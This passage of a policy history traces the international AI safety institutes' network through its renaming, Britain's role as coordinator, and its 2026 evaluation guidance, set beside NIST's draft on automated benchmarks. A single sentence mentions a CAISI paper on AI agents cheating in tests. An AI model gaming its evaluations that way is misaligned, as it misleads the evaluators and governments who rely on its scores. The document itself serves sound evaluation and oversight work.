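UK AISI was more specific in February 2026, saying that Britain, as "Network Coordinator in 2026", would lead the work of turning the San Diego discussions into more detailed guidance. The mention of a year suggests another one-year term, but the members have not published a rule on terms. They also have not said whether the office of chair still exists or how they will choose the next coordinator.

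The change probably affected the Network's daily work less than the titles suggest. Britain had been organizing meetings and passing on information since 2024, and it had led or co-led all three joint tests, so its new role largely consisted of work it was already doing. The United States gave up formal leadership but remained a member and hosted the meeting at which the change took effect.

"Coordinator" also sounds more modest than "chair". The members may have wanted a title that did not seem to place Britain above the United States, but no document gives a reason for the choice. Narayan, however, described the role in ambitious terms, saying that Britain would "lead from the front" and "shape the global future of AI".

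Some observers doubt that there is much left to coordinate. The harshest assessment comes from *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a survey of AI governance, which calls the Network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal" on the grounds that the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. This overstates the case. The members wrote in the mission statement only that their work "may" include joint tests, so the United States had no commitment to withdraw from. The Network also credited the United States with input to the cybersecurity analysis in the second test. But the criticism does point to a practical limit. As Coordinator, Britain can call meetings and draft guidance, but it cannot make American officials take part in a test.

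### Who pressed for the new name

Only one published account names the governments behind the proposal that failed in Vancouver. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025), published in November, attributes it to the United States and Britain. Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, does not explain how this was known. The source may be an interview with Kim, whom the article quotes on the tensions within the Network ("safety risks don't suddenly disappear"). In MLex's summary of its July interview, however, Kim linked the proposal to the two countries' name changes but did not say who made it.

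The claim is plausible because both governments had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names. But Rachovitsa was inexact in writing that the United States took no part in the second and third joint tests. Adan and colleagues, who recorded every member's role in those tests, counted the United States as absent only from the third.

Rachovitsa's article also appeared before the San Diego meeting, so it cannot show who proposed the name the members adopted there. No known source shows who proposed it, or that the United States pressed the other members to accept it or threatened to leave if they refused.

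Circumstantial evidence suggests that the new name suited American officials. NIST had been avoiding the term "AI safety" since March 2025. In 2026 it renamed its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organizations that work with the agency, as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, FedScoop reported. NIST wrote that the consortium would help to establish "a new measurement science", a phrase close to the Network's new name. But the consortium changed its name after the Network did, and preferring the new name does not show that American officials pushed for it. Britain had a similar preference and had acted on it first.

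It is also unclear why members accepted a name change in December after some of them had blocked one in July. The July proposal, whose wording is not public, may have been for a different name. Members who objected to a name built around "security", for example, may have had no objection to "measurement". The adopted name describes work that all ten members could recognize as their own, including the French institute, which already had "evaluation" in its title. It uses neither the British institute's "security" nor the American center's "standards and innovation".

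Opinions may also have shifted. In October, Kim told MLex that the leading institutes were moving away from hypothetical threats posed by foundation models and toward the malicious use of AI. His remarks show that the emphasis had also changed outside London and Washington, but he did not say whether South Korea had been among the objectors in July. The end of the American term was then a convenient time for the members to announce a new leader and a new name together.

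Half the members still used "safety" in the names of their own institutes after the Network dropped the word from its name. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore kept it, as did Australia, which had announced its AI Safety Institute in November, just weeks before the Network's change.

### A new label or a narrower purpose

The new name has two main interpretations. One is that it was a cosmetic concession that helped keep the United States in the Network. The other is that the members narrowed their purpose from reducing risks to measuring capabilities.

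The two purposes lead to different work. An institute could show very reliably that a model answers 80% of a set of questions about growing dangerous viruses without investigating how often the model's safeguards stop beginners or how many people are likely to try.

The German Marshall Fund comes closest to treating the name as a matter of presentation. It advises Europeans to avoid the label "AI safety", and it counts the American decision to stay in the renamed Network among federal policies that include AI safety measures. Observers made similar arguments about the British institute. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, found that the institute's fundamental objectives had not changed with its name and suggested that the government may have wanted to align its message with its allies'. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, quotes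 Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation: "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." But Carson was expressing a hope, and neither source is about the Network.

The Network's own history is stronger evidence for this interpretation. Its first joint test, run under the Biden administration and the old name, tried out testing methods and did not examine dangerous capabilities, so measurement was central to the Network's work from the beginning. Some members also still describe their joint work in terms of safety. In June 2026 the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated its page on the February 2025 language test. The page now credits the test to the Network under its new name but still describes it as a test of how well models "follow safety rules". The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute still lists guidance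 on AI safety among the Network's joint projects and links to the mission statement under the old name.

There is much less evidence that the United States made the name change a condition of its membership. American officials had taken part in the meetings in Paris and Vancouver while the Network still had "safety" in its name. The new name may have made it easier for them to defend American membership in Washington, but no official has said so publicly.

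The members' own texts are the best evidence that the purpose narrowed. The 2024 mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used the word "risks" seven times. In it, the members wanted to minimize harm and planned research on "risks and capabilities". The British announcement of December 2025 contains neither "risk" nor "harm", and "safety" appears only in the network's old name. The stated aim is to measure and evaluate "the capabilities of advanced AI". The announcement is a press release rather than a founding document, and the members have not publicly withdrawn the mission statement, but they have not published a new one that restores the missing words either.

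The Network's program seems to have narrowed too. UK AISI's two accounts of the Network's work in 2026 are almost entirely about evaluation, which had been one of three research tracks. The Network may have stopped working on synthetic content because its members had finished their research agenda on it.

The change is more significant for risk assessment. In their joint statement of November 2024, the members had wanted assessments to connect test results with real-world harm. In February 2026, UK AISI listed as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models", or theories of how the characteristic being measured could lead to harm. A test meant to warn governments of a danger needs such a theory, while a test of reading comprehension does not, so there is a sensible reason to leave the question open. But the members did not set out this distinction as an agreed rule.

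Rachovitsa makes the fullest case that such changes matter, although the article was about British and American policy and appeared before the Network adopted its new name. Rachovitsa argues that a risk remains speculative until somebody researches it, so a government that funds work only on "demonstrable risks" may never get the evidence that would show whether other risks are real. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) treats the renaming of the British and American institutes as part of a wider pattern, along with the change in the international summits' titles from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". It acknowledges that each change had its own cause, but finds that together they moved public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release.

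By contrast, CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the new focus as broader than the old one, because it covers "capabilities and risks" where the Network had concentrated on safety frameworks. That is a possible reading of "evaluation", but the British government mentioned only capabilities in its announcement.

On balance, the members narrowed their stated purpose, but their technical work changed less because much of it had always been about methods. The subjects of future joint tests would be a better guide to the network's work than its name. The two tests of 2025 covered privacy, crime and fraud as well as cybersecurity, so they examined harms and not only abilities. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no joint test published since those two.

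## 2026: US evaluation guidance and the network's shared practices

### Two announcements of one consensus

On 13 February 2026, NIST announced that the Network had published a list of key practices and open questions for testing AI. The list came out of the San Diego workshops, but much of the announcement is about CAISI. NIST credited the center with founding the Network and used the AI Action Plan's language to describe the center's aims there, including countering "authoritarian influence". It also said the "preliminary consensus" reflected many of CAISI's efforts, such as its new draft guidance on automated benchmark tests.

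UK AISI set out the practices that month in a post that doesn't mention CAISI's draft or any national interest. Like the British government in December, it justified the work by the need for trust in AI.

Nothing in the list is specifically American. Its advice to state objectives, document methods and report uncertainty would be just as useful to a Chinese laboratory. The phrase about authoritarian influence therefore reflects the administration's reason for taking part in the Network rather than anything the members agreed there. NIST did not explain how better testing would counter such influence. Officials may have hoped that governments using the Network's methods would have less use for Chinese ones, but this is a guess.

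The dates do not show whether CAISI shaped the consensus. The workshops took place in early December, CAISI released its draft on 30 January, and the list followed two weeks later. CAISI's staff may have brought a nearly finished text to San Diego or taken ideas home from the workshops. In the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST said the draft drew on CAISI's work with leading American AI organizations and on research at NIST "and beyond", but did not mention the Network. Better evidence of CAISI's influence came in July, when the other members named the draft as a source.

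### The eight points, applied to a bad evaluation

The eight points are short and general, so an invented case helps show their purpose. Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions in Swahili, and hires a company to test a model for it. The company gives the model 50 multiple-choice questions from an English medical exam, and the model gets 44 right (88%). The company then sends it 50 dangerous requests, such as how to get opioids without a prescription, and its grading software counts 35 refusals (70%). The company averages the two figures and reports that the model "scores 79% on healthcare", three points ahead of a rival.

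| Point of consensus | What the company did wrong |
|---|---|
| Set clear objectives | It never wrote down what the ministry needed to know, which was whether patients would get sound advice |
| Be transparent, so that others can repeat the test | It left the prompts, settings and model version out of the report |
| Match the model's performance to the purpose | It let the model reason at length, although the chatbot will have to answer at once |
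| Build in quality assurance | Nobody read the transcripts, and ten of the 35 "refusals" were empty replies from a software fault |
| Report each evaluation separately | It averaged medical knowledge with resistance to misuse |
| Make headline findings easy to understand | "79% on healthcare" sounds clear but tells the ministry nothing it can act on |
| Strengthen validity | It gave no margin of error and did not test under realistic conditions |
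| Consider languages and cultures | It tested only in English |

Two of these faults change the numbers. Without the ten empty replies, the model refused 25 of 40 dangerous requests, or 62.5%. The standard error of the average is ½ × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 4 percentage points. The three-point lead over the rival could therefore easily be due to chance.

The Network's own work supports the last point in the table most firmly, since the 2025 language test had found jailbreaking more successful in several languages than in English. But the ministry could not tell from any of the eight points whether a model that refuses 62.5% of dangerous requests is good enough, because the members agreed on how to test and report but set no pass marks.

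They also listed five questions on which they and the industry had not agreed. The first was whether evaluators should start from a "risk model". For the chatbot, a risk model would trace how a wrong answer about a dose could lead to an overdose, and estimate how many patients would act on it without asking a pharmacist. Some participants in San Diego pointed out that many tests, including public benchmarks, do not measure risk.

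Two further questions were what evaluators with little money should do first, and which methods evaluators should keep private because publishing them would help people reproduce dangerous abilities. Participants could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, given the range of tests it would have to fit. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but not on how to do so. The ministry's chatbot, for example, might combine a model with a database of drug guidelines and a filter for dangerous requests. If the database is out of date, even an excellent model will give bad advice.

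### What CAISI recommended in NIST AI 800-2

CAISI's draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), is voluntary guidance for technical staff at organizations that build, deploy or independently test AI. NIST described automated benchmarks as common and especially useful for organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but cautioned that they cannot meet every objective. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), CAISI considers them best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well when the right answer is a matter of opinion or when people take part in the task.

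The guidance follows the order of an evaluator's work. The evaluator first defines the objective, including what the test should measure and how somebody will use the result. The evaluator then chooses benchmarks and records whether each one measures the ability directly or is only a proxy for it. In the ministry's case, an exam score is a proxy for good advice to patients.

The second stage is the test itself. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers, lists CAISI's four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity (whether results hold outside the test), cost control and performance optimization. These principles can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes scores easy to compare, but a model that needs a different prompt will look weaker than it is. CAISI also advised evaluators to track their runs and look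 for bugs, and Smith reports that it singled out internet access as an especially important choice. A model that can search the web may find the benchmark's answers there.

In the third stage, evaluators analyze and report their results. CAISI wanted them to give standard errors or confidence intervals, to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and to claim no more than the test supports. It listed the release of transcripts as an "emerging" practice.

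A separate document, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics in more detail. It proposes generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can account for differences between questions as well as between AI models. NIST tried the approach on results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks and reported that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

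The Princeton researchers praised the draft's structure but thought CAISI had concentrated too much on accuracy. Suppose two AI agents each attempt the same 100 tasks five times, and both are 70% accurate. Agent A always fails the same 30 tasks, while agent B has a 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Agent A would complete 70 tasks in all five runs, but agent B would complete only about 17 on average, since 0.7⁵ is roughly 0.17. An operator can avoid giving agent A the tasks it fails, but can't do this with agent B because its failures are unpredictable.

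According to the comment, CAISI had treated the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers wanted to make repeated runs a basic requirement, along with tests in which the evaluator rewords instructions or introduces faults. They based this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability barely improved. The researchers called the findings preliminary and acknowledged using a limited set of benchmarks. They had also developed the measures they were recommending. The distinction between the two agents is sound regardless of how the newest models would score.

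Civil rights and civil society organizations also wrote in, commending the work and offering suggestions to "strengthen and expand" it in the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They addressed their praise to the "Center for AI Safety and Innovation", which mixes the institute's old and new names.

There is no known revision of the draft. The comment period closed on 31 March, and CAISI did not plan to publish the comments. The Network's own document, finished in July, still cited the initial public draft, so the members built on American guidance that NIST had not finalized.

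### The two texts side by side

*Best Practice* (2026), the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the automated evaluation of large language models. The table's entries for the American draft come from NIST's notice and the summaries by Smith and the Princeton researchers.

| Subject | NIST draft, January 2026 | Network document, July 2026 |
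|---|---|---|
| Readers | Developers, deployers and independent testers | Independent testers |
| Objective | State what to measure and how the result will serve | The same; refers to NIST for detail |
| Choice of benchmark | Record whether it is a direct measure or a stand-in | The same; also check difficulty, quality, leaked questions and cost |
| Design principles | Comparability, external validity, cost control, performance optimization | The first three, "guided by" the NIST draft |
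| Drawing out performance | Fourth design principle | A section of its own, under the name "capability elicitation" |
| Repeated attempts | Balance uncertainty against cost | The same |
| Internet access | A consequential choice, because models may look up answers | Switch it off unless the test needs it |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors or confidence intervals | The same, or credible intervals |
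| Transcripts | Consider releasing them | Keep full logs, read a sample and scan the rest with software |
| Claims about results | Qualify them and do not overgeneralize | Interpretation of results is out of scope |

This overlap would prove little by itself, because standard errors and clear objectives are ordinary good practice that two groups of specialists could arrive at independently. The explicit credits are stronger evidence. The members mention the NIST draft ten times before the glossary, mostly to refer readers to it for more detail, and they took three of its four design principles in the same order. UK AISI wrote that the guidance builds on existing publications, "most notably NIST AI 800-2". Britain was leading the project and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the American contribution, so this acknowledgment is more convincing than NIST's claim in February.

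It is unclear how much of the July text Americans wrote, because the members did not name its authors. Australia says that its institute contributed, and Britain had said it would lead the work. Every page is marked "OFFICIAL", a security classification that the British and Australian governments use. The traceable American contributions are three sources: the NIST draft, a CAISI paper on how agents cheat in tests, and a joint paper by CAISI and UK AISI on reading test logs. The joint paper also suggests that the two institutes kept doing research together, although the United States had not been listed as a participant in the 2025 tests.

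The shared practices also draw on other members' work. The Network recommends Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot for running tests and repeatedly refers readers to a Singaporean starter kit. For statistics, the bibliography lists HiBayES, a British framework, but not NIST AI 800-3.

The members wanted to be more specific than NIST about elicitation, and they drew on British practice to do so. They describe adjusting a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. To avoid it, they recommend dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompt and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final test.

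Dividing a benchmark this way removes a bias but makes the final score less certain. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use five for experiments, 145 for tuning and 50 for the final test. A score of 70% has a standard error of about 3.2 points on all 200 questions and about 6.5 points on 50. The members knew that small benchmarks pose a problem. They call the percentages a rule of thumb and note that the absolute number of questions matters more, so an evaluator with thousands of questions can keep most of them for the final test.

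The Network's own tests had shown automated graders to be lenient, so it also advises evaluators to check a grader against human judgment on a representative sample and to consider using several graders. More generally, it warns that evaluators who want to automate grading may drift toward testing abilities that are easy to grade automatically instead of the ones they care about.

On reliability, the members recommend several attempts per question, within the budget, to reduce uncertainty. The Princeton researchers' comment had criticized this approach in CAISI's draft. For agents, however, the members refer readers to the Princeton group's research.

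In a footnote, the members observe that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity is also one of the principles they took from NIST. The code dates from July 2025, six months before CAISI's draft, so the overlap does not show the influence on European rules that CSIS had hoped the United States would gain through the Network. Both sides probably drew on older ideas in measurement science. Companies may still benefit, because a test that follows the American recommendations should partly meet the European requirement.

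### What the July document leaves out

The members restricted the guidance to existing tests that software can score. They excluded red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of human uplift, and "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Several of these are the methods an institute would most need to assess severe dangers. Unlike a multiple-choice test, an uplift study can show whether a model would help a beginner in a virus laboratory.

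The restriction is easier to defend as a first step than as a long-term plan. The members expected new testing organizations to begin with automated tests, and a document that covered everything would have taken much longer. They also said they might cover the excluded subjects later. In the meantime, evaluators can still apply the guidance to dangerous knowledge, and the members suggest assessing the risk that people will misuse a model for cyberattacks as one purpose of an evaluation.

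The July guidance makes no recommendation about languages, which is harder to explain. In February the members had agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, and they had lessons about translation, human annotators and misleading averages from two large multilingual tests. The July guidance also has no section devoted to the February advice to report each evaluation separately and make headline findings understandable. A testing company could follow the guidance closely and still give the health ministry a single average based on English questions.

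### Follow-up papers from Singapore, Canada and France

Three members each wrote a paper on one open question, and UK AISI summarized the papers when the Network met in Seoul. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems and advised evaluators to identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment, and measure both the result and how the system reaches it. It also favored combining fixed rules, AI graders and human judgment. For the ministry's chatbot, a fixed rule could check that an answer about a dose contains the right number, an AI grader could judge whether the answer is clear, and a doctor could review cases where they differ.

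Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation department, ISED. It called good reporting a prerequisite for informed decisions and meaningful oversight. But it allowed for "selective disclosure," under which evaluators should explain their purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about chemical weapons or prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, to prevent misuse and keep the questions out of training data. Thurnherr gave similar advice in 2025 on what the American and British institutes should share. Both approaches make it harder for others to repeat a test, because they lack the withheld material.

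The French institute, INESIA, recommended that evaluators with scarce resources first ask what decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. It also recommended starting with a light test and going deeper only if that finds signs of a problem. For example, if a ministry would reject any model that reveals how to get opioids, 20 requests in Swahili might settle the matter before anyone pays to give the model a medical exam. This approach saves money, but it works only if the light test can detect the problem. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 2% of requests, 20 requests will miss the problem about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

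ISED lists a fourth contribution to the series that UK AISI did not mention in July, from the safety unit of the European AI Office. UK AISI listed no paper on risk models or report templates, the other two questions from February. None of the papers it summarized came from the United States.

### New Delhi, Seoul and the months after

Both institutes had announced in February that the Network's discussions would continue at the India AI Impact Summit. UK AISI expected the members to compare lessons, try out their approaches on real uses of AI and agree on priorities for the next phase. There is no known account of what the members did in New Delhi. They may have met without publishing anything, as they did at other times, and could have chosen the follow-up papers as one of their priorities there.

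The Seoul meeting in July is better documented. The members met with industry leaders and civil society organizations alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. UK AISI says the members showed each other testing tools, including its new *Engineering Playbook*, and discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents. The July documents list the same ten members as in November 2024. UK AISI abbreviates the group's name as "NAAIMES", while the Canadian government uses "AAIMES Network".

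The members planned further guidance, particularly on agents, but none was known to have been published by early December 2026. On 24 November, the American institute released a draft on uplift, another subject missing from the July document. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) was released for public comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence.

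The uplift draft is consistent with NIST's January announcement that CAISI expected to write voluntary guidelines for further types of evaluation. The United States has again drafted guidance before the Network. In July, the Network's members referred readers who wanted advice on uplift studies to the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. If the members take up the subject themselves, they will have a NIST draft to start from, as they did with automated tests.

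The US government also continued to work with American companies, outside the Network, on tests for dangerous AI abilities. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the American institute (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

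### The priorities of 2024 two years later

The mission statement of November 2024 had named four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The work of 2026 continues some parts of each.

| Priority in 2024 | What continued in 2026 | What has no visible successor |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI | Papers on testing methods | The agenda on synthetic content; new pledges of research money |
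| Common best practices for testing, and possibly joint tests | The consensus points and the July guidance | Joint tests, with none published since July 2025 |
| Shared approaches, for example to interpreting results | Advice on presenting results clearly | A common way to interpret them |
| Engagement with countries in all regions | Guidance that anyone can download; the February point on languages and cultures | New members; detailed advice on testing in other languages |

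Testing practice shows the clearest continuity, because 20 months after the San Francisco meeting the members had a document that outsiders could use. It advises testers to record settings, begin with small runs and compare early results with the developer's published scores. These steps would probably have caught the faulty setting behind Singapore's low arithmetic score in the first joint test. They could not have removed the differences caused by the prompts, because the members accept that the right prompt depends on the purpose of the test.

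The gap in interpretation matters more than the others. Two governments that follow the July guidance can be more confident that a score is right, but they still have no shared view of what it means. It may be up to each government to decide how much risk to accept, but a risk model would address the technical question of whether a given score on virology questions predicts any real help to someone trying to make a weapon.

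The members may resume joint tests as part of their work on agents. They can already draw on the problems with grading and tools in their 2025 agent test. A new exercise would show whether ten institutes following the same written practices get results closer to one another than three did in 2024.
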